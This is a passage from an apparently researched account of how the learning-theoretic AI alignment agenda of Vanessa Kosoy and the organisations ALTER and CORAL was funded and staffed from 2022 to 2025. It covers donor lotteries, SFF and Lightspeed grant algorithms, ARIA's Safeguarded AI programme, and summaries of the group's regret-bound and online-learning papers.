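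It is harder to trace what happened to the regrant for Weinstein's salary. eJewishPhilanthropy reported that about one million shekels, or $288,000, had reached ALTER's account. That is close to the main grant alone, since the shekel had lost value against the dollar during 2022 and the same million would have been worth more in the spring. It leaves little room for another $200,000. Perhaps the regrant never arrived in full, or perhaps Manheim left it out when he described ALTER's losses. (The newspaper also called the donation money for iodised salt, though the Future Fund's description doesn't mention salt at all.)

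Weinstein's advertised salary gives a rough upper limit on what the agenda received. ALTER made its offer in about June 2022, and a year later it was recruiting a new researcher. At the top of the advertised range, his pay for that year would have been $180,000, but it was probably much less. ALTER hasn't published who paid him after November 2022. In January 2023 he was still working with Kosoy while ALTER looked for money to replace his FTX grant.

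As far as the public record shows, FTX's collapse didn't directly threaten Kosoy's position, because her income did not depend on ALTER's funds. The collapse mainly hurt the attempt to build a team around her.

### A lottery winner and a disappointing hire

ALTER soon found a replacement for the regrant. In June 2023 it said it had been promised money from an effective altruism donor lottery to fund a researcher on the agenda.

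In a donor lottery, people pool the money they mean to give to charity, and a random draw decides which of them chooses where the whole pool goes. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pool, so someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing all $100,000. On average that person directs $5,000, the same as by giving alone. But only the winner has to research where to give, and the larger sum can justify more research. Few people would spend a month studying mathematical alignment research to place $5,000, but the month may be worth it for $100,000.

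This makes a lottery winner a plausible funder for work as hard to assess as Kosoy's. Lottery money is also a precarious way to pay for a post, because next year's winner will probably have other interests. ALTER named neither the winner nor the amount. By the end of 2023, a separate US project under Ashgro was managing the earlier money for an additional researcher, presumably the lottery money.

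ALTER also admitted in June 2023 that its first hire for the agenda "was not as successful as hoped". It didn't say what Weinstein had worked on or what had gone wrong. In future, Kosoy would give researchers more guidance and spend more time with them, and would hire people only once she and ALTER had a concrete understanding of what they planned to do. ALTER also called a research manager critical, but it had no money for one and expected the right person to be hard to find.

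The first of these changes reversed the job advertisement's promise of little or no guidance. It also complicates Kosoy's answer to Soares two months earlier, that her agenda could absorb more people because its problems could be worked on in parallel. The problems may well be separable, but if every newcomer needs a good deal of Kosoy's time, her time limits how fast the group can grow, however much money it has. One hire is weak evidence for this, particularly one whose funding collapsed within months of the offer. ALTER didn't blame the disruption for the result, though the disruption is unlikely to have helped.

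Screening for concrete plans can also exclude strong mathematicians from other fields, who may not have a good plan by the interview because Kosoy's problems take months to understand. It favours people who have already studied the theory in their own time, and there were few of them.

### The $50,000 prize

Since September 2022, Kosoy had also been trying to find such people through a prize. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* (Kosoy, 2022) offered $50,000 on ALTER's behalf for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for offering the prize was hiring. ALTER would consider a winner for a research job but did not guarantee one.

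Entrants could choose from eight topics. One was learning in environments with traps, the subject of her 2019 paper. Another was whether infra-Bayesianism helps with the "grain-of-truth problem", which arises when agents try to model each other.

An entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. Kosoy's examples of earlier results that would have qualified included the main definition in infra-Bayesian physicalism and the theorems she and Appel had proved about it. Outsiders therefore had about twelve months to match some of the best work that the agenda's founders had done over several years.

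Kosoy would pick three finalists. She, Appel, Filan and Adam Shimi would then each score them from 0 to 4, and the highest total would win if it reached 12 out of 16. No single judge could block an entry that the other three scored 4, but Kosoy and Appel together could block any entry by scoring it low enough. The rules excluded the judges and their close relatives and partners, ALTER's board, and anyone ALTER employed or supported.

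A prize appeals to a small nonprofit because it pays only for success, but the entrants bear the risk. A mathematician who thought a year's work had a one in four chance of winning would have expected winnings of $12,500, about a fifth of the lowest salary in ALTER's job advertisement. Kosoy offered comments on well-written proposals but promised no mentoring, and she saw it as an advantage that the contest would identify people who could work with minimal guidance. By the time the contest closed, ALTER had decided that its researchers needed more guidance than that.

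The announcement named no donor. At the time, ALTER still had its main FTX grant, which was partly for regrants. In January 2023, with that money set aside, ALTER said it was still funding the prize, so it must have expected to pay from another source. SFF's general support was the largest of ALTER's other grants, so it is the most likely source, but ALTER did not confirm this.

The prize was never paid. One reader had praised Kosoy for announcing it more than a year ahead, when similar contests often closed before people were ready to enter. But a reply under the announcement reports that there was only one submission, which the judges found insufficient. Interest in the subject was much wider, with well over 100 people on a list of those interested in mathematical alignment research by December 2023. ALTER had begun to introduce them to one another.

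## 2023 and 2024: Lightspeed Grants, a separate US project and MIRI's change of direction

ALTER's next large grant came from a new funding round called Lightspeed Grants. Nearly all of the money was for the learning-theoretic agenda, so Kosoy could hire again, but the grant did little for ALTER's other projects.

Lightspeed Grants opened for applications in June 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran the round, and Jaan Tallinn was its main funder. Oliver Habryka, who had written up Kosoy's first LTFF grant, led it. He thought existing grantmakers took too long to answer and that donors often waited to see whether someone else would fund a project first, which he called "donor-chicken". Lightspeed promised an application that took an hour or two and an answer within 60 days. About five evaluators would judge the applications. Lightspeed had a budget of $5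 million at launch but eventually recommended $9.62 million in grants.

### How several opinions become one grant

Lightspeed adapted its method from SFF's S-Process (the S stands for simulation). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* lists Habryka as one of the S-Process's five developers. Each recommender enters a curve for each applicant, showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. The funders enter similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one can allocate. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving the next slice of money to whichever applicant their curves rank highest at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting, and the funders make the final decision.

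Suppose Ana scores the first dollar for a mathematics group at 10, and her score falls steadily to 0 at $300,000. Her best alternative always scores 5, so she stops giving to the group once it has $150,000. Ben's score starts at 8 and falls steadily to 0 at $200,000, and his best alternative always scores 4, so he stops at $100,000. If both have plenty to allocate, they take turns giving until the group has $100,000, half from each, and then Ana continues alone to $150,000. If Ben had thought the group worthless, it would still have received $150,000, but Ana would have had $50,000 less for other applicants. The size of a grant is therefore poor evidence of how many recommenders liked the applicant.

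Lightspeed shared costs slightly differently. Its algorithm first let each evaluator spend as if the others were giving nothing, then refunded any overlap. If four evaluators each gave the same organisation $1,000, each got $750 back to spend on their next choice. This process repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

Lightspeed and SFF's round for the second half of 2023 ran at the same time, with different recommenders but similar applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid giving anyone too much, SFF started from Lightspeed's decisions and decided only what to add. If Lightspeed had already given the mathematics group $120,000, Ben would have added nothing and Ana $30,000.

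### A large grant with little for ALTER's core work

ALTER announced in December 2023 that it had won $339,900. It said $316,900 came from Lightspeed for learning-theory research and mathematical alignment. SFF added $23,000, to be used first for general expenses and then for learning theory. The Lightspeed grant was the third largest in Lightspeed's first batch, behind those to Orthogonal and FAR AI, two other AI safety groups.

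SFF's published results give the same total but list the whole $339,900 under Lightspeed, with the last $23,000 as a second batch, and describe all of it as general support. Tallinn supplied the money either way, so the difference matters mainly for how ALTER could spend it. ALTER's version is more convincing on that point because SFF's table lists "General Support" for almost every organisation whose purpose it states, and ALTER had no obvious reason to invent a restriction on its own money.

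If ALTER was right, 93% of the award was earmarked. ALTER's annual budget was about the size of its main FTX grant, roughly $300,000, so the other $23,000 would have covered about four weeks of its costs. It had also just returned its unspent FTX money. In December ALTER still expected its cash to cover core operations until the end of 2024, but it had not settled how to allocate the money and had none for new projects outside learning theory. By May 2024, ALTER said its core work had not been fully funded for the year. A contract for Manheim to advise the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, on biological risks then greatly improved its position.

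The link between the two rounds may have contributed to the shortage. If SFF's recommenders thought ALTER should receive $339,900 in total, Lightspeed's $316,900 left only $23,000 for them to add. Without the Lightspeed grant, they might have recommended the full amount as general support, much as they had recommended $400,000 in 2022. SFF's description of the process includes no adjustment for restricted grants, so a dollar reserved for Kosoy's mathematics may have counted as much towards ALTER's total as a dollar for biosecurity or salt. This is speculative because the recommenders' curves for ALTER are not public.

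### The project inside Ashgro

By the end of 2023 the agenda also had a US base. ALTER later called it ALTER-US, while its donation page used the name LTER. Legally it was part of Ashgro. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a sponsored project becomes a project of Ashgro, which employs the person who leads it. In return, Ashgro typically takes 5% to 10% of the project's revenue. This can be a good deal for a group of two or three people, who would otherwise have to set up and run their own charity.

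ALTER said the new project would fund learning-theory work outside Israel, but did not explain in detail why this needed a separate project. A US charity could take money from private foundations and donor-advised funds that give only to US public charities. It also avoided a repeat of the months when ALTER's Israeli bank had blocked money from abroad. Keeping the agenda's money apart from ALTER's made it easier to show donors that their grants for mathematics had been spent on it.

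ALTER described the US project as independent, but Kosoy and Manheim were also in charge of it. In May 2024 ALTER said it was separating the work more fully.

ALTER said it might recommend that Lightcone send part of the $316,900 to the US project. There is no public record of whether Lightcone did so or how much it sent, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the Lightspeed grant the Israeli and US organisations each received.

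### Szucs on quantum mechanics, then Appel

The US project's first hire was Gergely Szucs, who had joined by the end of 2023. His first task was to finish a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory of agents that reason about a universe containing them. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Szucs (2024) tested whether the theory could make sense of the physics of the actual universe.

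In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Physicists disagree about what happens to the results that an observer doesn't see. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum state collapses to a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses and all the results occur, in different branches of the universe. This makes it hard to explain why an observer should expect to see one result rather than another.

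In Szucs's simplified model, an agent with a memory tape acts on a quantum environment without wavefunction collapse. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurable quantity separately, but the model makes no assumption about how the quantities are correlated. The agent's belief is therefore a set of probability distributions, as in the rest of infra-Bayesianism. Szucs then used the "bridge transform" to work out which versions of the agent exist. Kosoy and Appel had introduced the transform in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* to work out which computations a universe runs.

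Several versions of the agent can exist at once, as in many worlds. If the Born rule makes a version's record of observations very likely, the highest probability the set gives to that version not existing is close to zero. If the record is very unlikely, that highest probability is close to one. The agent's experience therefore approximately matches the Copenhagen probabilities, though Szucs found counterexamples to an exact match.

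In a comment on the post, Kosoy called this "a milestone result" and said she had not been sure the approach would work at all. She argued that alignment needs a rigorous theory of what exists and what an agent can know about it, and that quantum mechanics is a hard test of any such theory. This is a reasonable justification for spending alignment money on a physics paper, because Kosoy's alignment protocol asks an AI to find its user among the computations running in the universe, and the universe is quantum mechanical. The test was limited because Szucs built the division between agent and environment into the model, whereas a full theory would have to derive it. Kosoy also wrote that someone needed to recheck the result in a newer version of the theory, which drops the rule that an agent can never want a program to stop.

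Kosoy had said that the Copenhagen interpretation can give two observers contradictory beliefs when one is part of the system the other is measuring. One reader doubted that the older interpretations' problems were as serious as she suggested, replying that the two observers disagree only about when the collapse happened and that their measurements never conflict. Kosoy's stronger objection was that Copenhagen gives no way to compute expected value for an agent that cares about things it will never observe.

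Szucs's tentative next project was closer to the centre of the agenda. It was on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which measures how much reward a learner must give up to gain information.

Alexander Appel had joined the US project by May 2024. ALTER did not say what it had hired him to do, but he already knew the theory as its co-author. Szucs had needed more guidance, and he credited Kosoy with mentorship, the question behind his paper and several of its central ideas. Both hires fit the stricter policy ALTER adopted after its experience with Weinstein.

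Neither salary is public. In May 2024, ALTER said the US work had produced "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs". That seems harsh, since the same update mentioned Szucs's paper.

### Research by MATS scholars

Kosoy also gained researchers whom neither ALTER nor the US project had to pay. In the first half of 2024 she mentored scholars in the MATS programme. MATS describes her mentoring as a weekly hour-long group call, replies to messages within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts.

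One scholar, Ali Cataltepe, worked on a problem that makes many learning algorithms impractical. These algorithms represent the environment as an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states, and their running time grows with the number of states. An environment with 20 independent on/off switches can be described in 20 short entries, but an automaton that tracks all the switches together has 2²⁰ states, or more than a million. A learner that has to consider each state separately can't take advantage of the shorter description.

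*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) formalised a way to build complicated machines by wiring simpler ones together. The length of a machine's description then depends on its parts rather than on its total number of states. A string machine can also produce other string machines while it runs, which lets it perform computations that need more than a fixed amount of memory. Cataltepe and Kosoy proved that, under certain conditions, such a machine finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They did not give an algorithm that learns string machines from experience. But Kosoy later listed learning from composed parts among her group's main research areas, so the project was close to her priorities.

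Another scholar wrote *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, expanding a draft by Kosoy about how learning agents might come to cooperate. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points a round if both do and 1 point if neither does, but a player who refuses while the other cooperates gets more than 3. Both refusing forever is stable, because neither player gains by changing alone. If the players are patient, steady cooperation and many other patterns can also be stable, and standard game theory does not settle which one they will reach. The post says that Kosoy's proposed algorithm "arguably" leads infra-Bayesian learners to outcomes where neither can do better without the other doing worse, which rules out mutual refusal. It presents this as a direction for research.

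Cataltepe and Kosoy thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity, for a grant made as part of MATS. The grant paid for research on the agenda, but none of it counts as income for ALTER or its US project. MATS worked better than ALTER's $50,000 prize, which nobody won. The comparison is a little unfair, because MATS scholars had a mentor and could build on ideas Kosoy had already sketched. But Kosoy had been short of people who could start with little help, and the programme let her guide several newcomers in one weekly call.

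### MIRI gives up on technical research as its main hope

While the agenda was gaining staff, MIRI, its oldest supporter, was losing confidence in this kind of work. MIRI (2024) announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and saw more hope in an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years, whereas Kosoy thought the danger was probably several decades off.

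In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that the organization was still supporting "various technical research programs". One staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

In June, however, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its own fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding, but decided against it. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of work for a little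 over a month and had not yet found funding.

MIRI's leaders made the decision because they no longer believed that mathematical theory would arrive soon enough to help, an objection that also applied to Kosoy's agenda. They were not short of money, as MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two more years.

MIRI probably continued to support Kosoy for some time after its change of strategy. She was an outside associate, so the departure of the staff team did not by itself end her support. Her May 2024 paper with Cataltepe still gave a MIRI email address, though that is weak evidence that MIRI was paying her. Kosoy later named both MIRI and ARIA among the sources of the roughly $400,000 that her group had spent in the previous twelve months. ARIA's money for the agenda began in 2024 at the earliest, so the group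 probably spent some of MIRI's money in 2024 or later, although MIRI may have paid it earlier. The amount of MIRI's support and the date of its last payment are not public.

Kosoy's other personal grant, a two-year salary from the LTFF dating from January 2023, was also running out. In May 2024 ALTER was applying to other funders, partly to fund her work, and said it was "very excited" about a new funding stream from ARIA.

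## 2024 and 2025: the ARIA contract, the CORAL laboratory and the Manifund proposals

Kosoy's earlier funders had relied heavily on her reputation because few of them could judge the mathematics. But when ARIA was setting up a programme in 2024 to make AI safer through mathematical proof, the programme's director already wanted a way of describing uncertainty much like the one she and Appel had developed. His view mattered a great deal because ARIA lets each programme director select a portfolio of projects, with advice from expert reviewers.

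### Why ARIA wanted sets of probabilities

ARIA committed £59 million to the programme, which it called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He thought the usual tests of AI models gave too little assurance. If testers ask a model a thousand questions and get no dangerous answers, they still know little about how it will respond to questions they didn't ask. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation in a defined range, even if that range was infinite.

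Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" for this purpose. People would write, with AI help, a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings and a precise definition of harm. Other AI models would search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. He hoped to show that the method works in at least one practical field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

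The programme's theory strand, TA1.1, was to supply a common language for the models, definitions and proofs. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call for proposals of 11 April, offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It wanted the language to cover everything from differential equations to large language models, but each applicant needed to tackle only one potentially critical problem. Applicants had to define success, partly in terms a computer could check, and proving three properties of a new construction could be enough. ARIA did not yet want software, apart from early code to demonstrate an idea. These terms suited a group that produced definitions and theorems and had no benchmark scores.

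The language also had to handle both uncertainty where a modeller can give each outcome a probability and uncertainty where the modeller can only list the possible outcomes. ARIA suggested credal sets, the sets of probability distributions that serve as basic infra-Bayesian hypotheses, as "an elegant baseline" for combining the two. It also named imprecise probability among the approaches it would welcome.

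Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and engineers know only that the chance of a storm tonight is somewhere between 1% and 5%. The controller causes a blackout in one storm out of ten and never otherwise, so the chance of a blackout is between 0.1% and 0.5%. If the agreed limit is 0.3%, an engineer who settled on a best guess of 2% for the storm would get 0.2% and approve the controller. ARIA wanted the limit to hold for every model in the set, so this controller fails. With *C* for the set of models and *δ* for the limit, the requirement is

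$$\max_{P \in C} P(\text{harm}) \le \delta$$

This is the infra-Bayesian worst-case rule with harm in place of reward. An infra-Bayesian agent whose only goal was to avoid blackouts would rank controllers the same way.

Dalrymple knew of the connection before the call opened. In a list of research questions that ARIA drew up before a workshop in December 2023, he described a structure that computer scientists had devised to combine chance, open possibilities and programs that never finish. It is a convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. For example, if a program prints heads with probability 0.5, prints tails with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the missing 0.2 is the probability that it never finishes. He noted that much the same structure had appeared independently, under the name "homogeneous ultracontributions", in work "motivated entirely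 by AI safety", citing Kosoy and Appel's work on infra-Bayesian physicalism. He asked whether someone could unify the two versions.

Two groups with different aims arrived at the definition separately, which is some evidence that it is a natural one, though not that it will help anyone align AI systems.

ARIA's goals also only partly matched Kosoy's research. ARIA wanted people and AI assistants to write down models that others could audit, whereas Kosoy studies agents that learn about the world for themselves. ARIA cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about computing time, which is central to complexity theory, the field where Kosoy started out. However, her work with Cataltepe on string machines was partly about short descriptions.

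ARIA was also willing to wait longer for results than MIRI, which was giving up on mathematical theory in the same months. Dalrymple wrote that the agency focused on fundamental research that could open up new approaches to safety in 3 to 10 years.

### A closed project with no published sum

ARIA accepted Kosoy's proposal under the title "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists it among 22 theory projects, most of them at British universities, and gives ALTER as her institution. The page marks seven projects, including hers, as closed and the other 15 as active.

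ARIA has not published how much the project received. An even split of the £3.5 million among 22 projects would give each about £159,000 for the first year. This is only a rough guide, because the projects differ in size and some may have joined later.

The project's exact dates are not public either, but the call gives the likely ones. ARIA planned to notify applicants by 10 July 2024, sign agreements within eight weeks and fund the work until September 2025. At the end of 2024, ALTER expected its work for ARIA and RAND to cover most of its costs through September 2025, but it didn't know whether its contract income would continue beyond October.

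ARIA also planned a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million. This was a little over half the first year's budget, so ARIA could not have continued every project at the same level. Existing researchers had to submit new proposals for the second phase. ARIA has not said whether Kosoy submitted one, and "closed" may mean only that her project reached its planned end.

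According to an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled the programme's original machine learning strand, for which it had intended to give £18 million to a nonprofit, and converted the applications strand to replace it. This change is unlikely to explain why Kosoy's project closed, since most of the theory projects stayed active.

ARIA mainly funds people based in the UK, and it judged applicants from elsewhere partly on how the UK would benefit, compared with the next best British proposal. Kosoy's proposal faced this test, unlike most of the others, because she worked for an Israeli nonprofit alongside colleagues in a US project. Researchers in Pisa and Tallinn also won awards, so the rule didn't exclude foreign applicants, but it suggests that ARIA's reviewers valued her proposal in its own right. What she offered to do in the UK is not public.

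### Who received the money and what they owed for it

ARIA lists Kosoy under ALTER, her employer, but it paid Ashgro, with ALTER as a subcontractor. Kosoy was the principal investigator, responsible for the research, and also managed the US team.

ARIA asks joint applicants to choose a lead organisation and treats the others as the lead's subcontractors. Appel and Szucs worked for the US project inside Ashgro, so with Ashgro as the lead, one agreement could fund researchers in both countries.

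ALTER called the agreement a contract, but legally it was probably a grant. ARIA reserves its research contracts for more mature technology, and it expected the theory awards to use its grant agreement for basic research. The signed agreement is not public, but ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2023), the template that the call pointed applicants to, shows the terms Ashgro would normally have had to accept.

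Under the template, a recipient may spend the money only on the agreed activities and may not change them without ARIA's written consent. ARIA pays actual costs when shown receipts or other evidence, and can ask for any unspent money back within 30 days. An independent accountant must certify the spending each year, and ARIA may audit it for up to seven years after the project ends. At each review, ARIA can raise or cut the grant, redefine what the researchers must deliver, or end the agreement. A later version, ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Agreement* (2024), makes these reviews quarterly. Kosoy and Manheim planned to attend a quarterly update and review meeting in February 2025.

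Kosoy's philanthropic money came with much lighter duties than ARIA's, as far as anyone has described them. The LTFF called its 2023 grant a two-year salary. ALTER could spend SFF's general support on anything it did. A general grant would have let Kosoy leave a hopeless problem for another one without asking, whereas ARIA's contract required her to discuss the change with Dalrymple first. ARIA did expect theoretical projects to change direction, however, and promised that its quarterly reports would be "light touch".

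ARIA also required its researchers to be useful to one another. It planned to survey them confidentially twice a year about how well their colleagues collaborated, and it wanted to know whether other projects were using each project's results. This requirement could be hard to meet for work on infra-Bayesianism, which even interested readers found difficult, particularly since many of the other projects used category theory, a branch of mathematics that plays little part in Kosoy's regret bounds.

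Ashgro took on a financial risk by signing. The template makes the lead recipient responsible for repaying ARIA even if it has already passed the money on, so ARIA could have demanded repayment from Ashgro if ALTER had misspent its share. An individual researcher could hardly carry that risk, which helps explain why a group of three people would give up part of its income to a fiscal sponsor.

In return, ARIA paid for overheads. Organisations outside universities can claim overheads of 25% of labour costs and 5% of external costs without proving their own rate. A salary bill of £80,000 would bring in an extra £20,000 for rent, accounting and management. These payments probably account for some of the unrestricted income that ALTER drew from the ARIA work.

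Under the template, recipients also may not obtain "duplicate funding" for the same activities. That could be awkward for Kosoy, who describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as the same work. ARIA allows other funders to contribute to a project, provided that ARIA pays only for costs actually incurred. So SFF or the LTFF could support her group at the same time, but the group could not charge ARIA for a month's salary that another funder had already covered.

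### Three papers on learning with incomplete hypotheses

By the end of 2024, ALTER was reporting substantial progress on the ARIA work. Two new papers followed in April and June 2025, both within the project's likely dates, so ARIA's money probably paid for some of the time spent on them.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) asked which problems an infra-Bayesian learner can learn. Appel presented the paper at COLT that summer. Earlier results covered particular kinds of problem, such as bandits with a linear structure. The paper covers any repeated choice in which each hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to each action and an adversary picks a distribution from that set, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far.

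Their main tool is a version of the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, the measure that Szucs had considered for his next project in 2024. It describes a contest on a single round. The learner has a current estimate of how the world works, written *M̄*, and chooses a probability *p* for each action *a*. An opponent then spreads weight *μ* over the hypotheses *M* in the learner's class *H*, trying to make the learner's choice look as bad as possible:

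$$\mathrm{dec}^{f}_{\varepsilon}(H,\overline M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\left\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^{M}-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\;\middle|\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}$$

Here *f*ᴹ(*a*) is the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under hypothesis *M*. The first expectation is the shortfall between the best reward possible under the hypotheses and the expected reward of the learner's choice. The second uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from observations. The opponent may use only hypotheses that the learner's actions would, on average, barely distinguish from the learner's estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner would soon detect from the data any hypothesis under which its choices earn much less than the best possible reward.

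Suppose the learner estimates that arm A is worth 0.5 and arm B 0.4, but under a rival hypothesis B is worth 0.9. A learner that always plays A never finds out which is right, and the opponent can impose the full shortfall of 0.4. If the learner instead plays B one round in ten, and each play of B separates the two hypotheses by a squared distance of 0.2, the average separation is 0.02. If the limit *ε*² is 0.01, the opponent can put only half its weight on the rival, so the shortfall drops to about 0.2. Playing B one round in five roughly halves the shortfall again, and loses only 0.02 a round if the learner's estimate was right.

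Appel and Kosoy call their version "fuzzy" because of the half weight. A stricter definition would exclude the rival altogether once it passed the limit, but theirs counts it with reduced weight, so the definition still gives some information about hypotheses that are fairly easy to detect.

From this coefficient they derived upper and lower bounds on regret. These bounds do not match, so the theory might guarantee only regret of order *T*^(3/4) on a problem where the best possible learner achieves √*T*. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000 versus 100, ignoring constants. But the bounds are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as a power of *T* with an exponent below 1, and therefore which ones a learner can master at a reasonable rate. Appel and Kosoy also improved on the best known bounds for linear bandits of this kind and for reinforcement learning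 with a small number of states. They did not address computing time, which Kosoy and Pathak took up for linear bandits in 2026.

Kosoy's journal paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) accepted in 2025, grew out of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the master's thesis she completed at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2024 under Shai Shalev-Shwartz. She gave an algorithm for bandits whose credal sets have a linear structure and proved an upper bound on its regret. For some special cases she also proved lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. The thesis is dated 10 May, more than two weeks before ARIA's deadline for proposals, so ARIA can't have paid for the original results.

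The third paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), drops probabilities and studies a learner that may name several possible outcomes at once. Suppose a music service is predicting what a listener will play after jazz, and the true rule is that this listener then plays either jazz or blues. "Jazz or blues" is a correct prediction, but "jazz or rock" is a mistake even if the listener does play jazz, because the rule excludes rock. If predictions could include excluded outcomes, the service could avoid every mistake by naming every kind of music.

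This is difficult because the service has data only on what the listener played. If it predicts "jazz or rock" and the listener plays jazz, the data may not reveal that the prediction was wrong. Kosoy links this to the apple tasting problem, in which a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by biting it.

She proved that, up to logarithmic factors, every class of rules falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the best possible learner's mistakes over *N* predictions stay below a constant, grow like √*N*, or grow in proportion to *N*. Over 10,000 predictions, a learner in the second group makes on the order of 100 mistakes, while one in the third never really improves. Rules of this kind are close to what ARIA wanted to model, since they specify what can happen but not how likely it is.

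None of these papers mentions a method for aligning a machine, and each settles a foundational question in Kosoy's programme. They did give funders a new kind of evidence. The LTFF's referees in 2020 came from a small circle of people who worked on alignment and often knew Kosoy, while the reviewers for COLT and JMLR were more likely to be learning theorists with no stake in the agenda. Their approval is good evidence that the mathematics is sound and interests specialists, though they had no reason to consider whether it would make AI safer.

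### SFF turns ALTER down and then funds CORAL

ALTER's finances remained insecure despite ARIA's money. It had hoped that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would pay for the rest of its budget and a reserve, but in 2024 it got only a small speculation grant, an advance that SFF can make before a round is complete. It got nothing in the main round, and SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists neither ALTER nor CORAL.

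SFF told ALTER that the round was oversubscribed, even though the fund had recommended $19.01 million, well above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million. One grantor added that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER thought this was a slight misunderstanding, because its policy work was almost entirely international and only its talent development was mainly domestic. Another grantor said that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate.

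ALTER called the second comment unfortunate, but it seems fair. A recommender who admired Kosoy's theorems but had no view on iodised salt could not tell how much of a general grant would fund the theorems. As ALTER reported them, neither comment was about the mathematics. SFF was also willing to fund abstract work that year, and recommended $213,000 for the Topos Institute, whose British branch also had a project in ARIA's theory strand. The refusal is therefore evidence about ALTER's appeal as a general organisation, but very weak evidence about what SFF's recommenders thought of the learning-theoretic agenda.

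Kosoy's team was by then moving out of ALTER. The feedback did not cause this, because ALTER had begun to separate the work before receiving it. By July 2025, ALTER described the team, CORAL, as a separate organisation with new support of its own, which ALTER still helped to administer. CORAL was not an independent charity, since Ashgro still received its grants. Kosoy was CORAL's research lead and remained ALTER's director of AI research.

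CORAL began with a smaller team than the US project because Szucs had decided to leave. Kosoy and Appel remained and were starting on compositional learning, the study of how a learner can exploit the fact that complicated things consist of simpler parts. Kosoy was also working with Jean-Marie Droz and mentoring Matthias Mayer through PIBBSS, a research programme that draws on the study of natural and social systems.

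The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate recommendations of $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER, both with Jaan Tallinn as the donor.

| SFF's 2025 recommendations | CORAL | ALTER |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $140,000 | $82,000 |
| Part already awarded as a speculation grant | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Part payable only if others give a matching sum | None | $22,000 |
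| Remainder, with no matching condition | $90,000 | None |
| Charity receiving the money | Ashgro | ALTER |

The totals include the speculation grants. ALTER had to raise $22,000 from other donors by 31 March 2026 to claim the last part of its award. SFF lists both awards as general support, but ALTER said its speculation grants were only for AI policy. By that account, Kosoy's research could receive all of CORAL's $140,000 but none of ALTER's $60,000.

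CORAL's support also seems to have been broader than ALTER's. SFF divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks, one general, one with a special interest in freedom and one with a special interest in fairness, though all of them could consider any eligible application. The general track recommended $47,000 for CORAL, the freedom track recommended $71,000, and the other $22,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores. ALTER's money came entirely from the freedom track. This is only modest evidence that several people liked CORAL, because an average can be high due to one enthusiast.

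Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were in the general track. Bourgon had named Kosoy as a significant contributor to MIRI's work in 2015, and Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment agenda does little to speed it up. SFF doesn't publish individual scores, so it is impossible to tell whether either of them favoured CORAL.

Leaving ALTER may have made the agenda easier to fund, but SFF also had different recommenders in 2025 and far more money, recommending $34.33 million in all. CORAL's share was about 0.4%. SFF recommended more for other small theoretical projects, including $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and $258,000 for John Wentworth's research.

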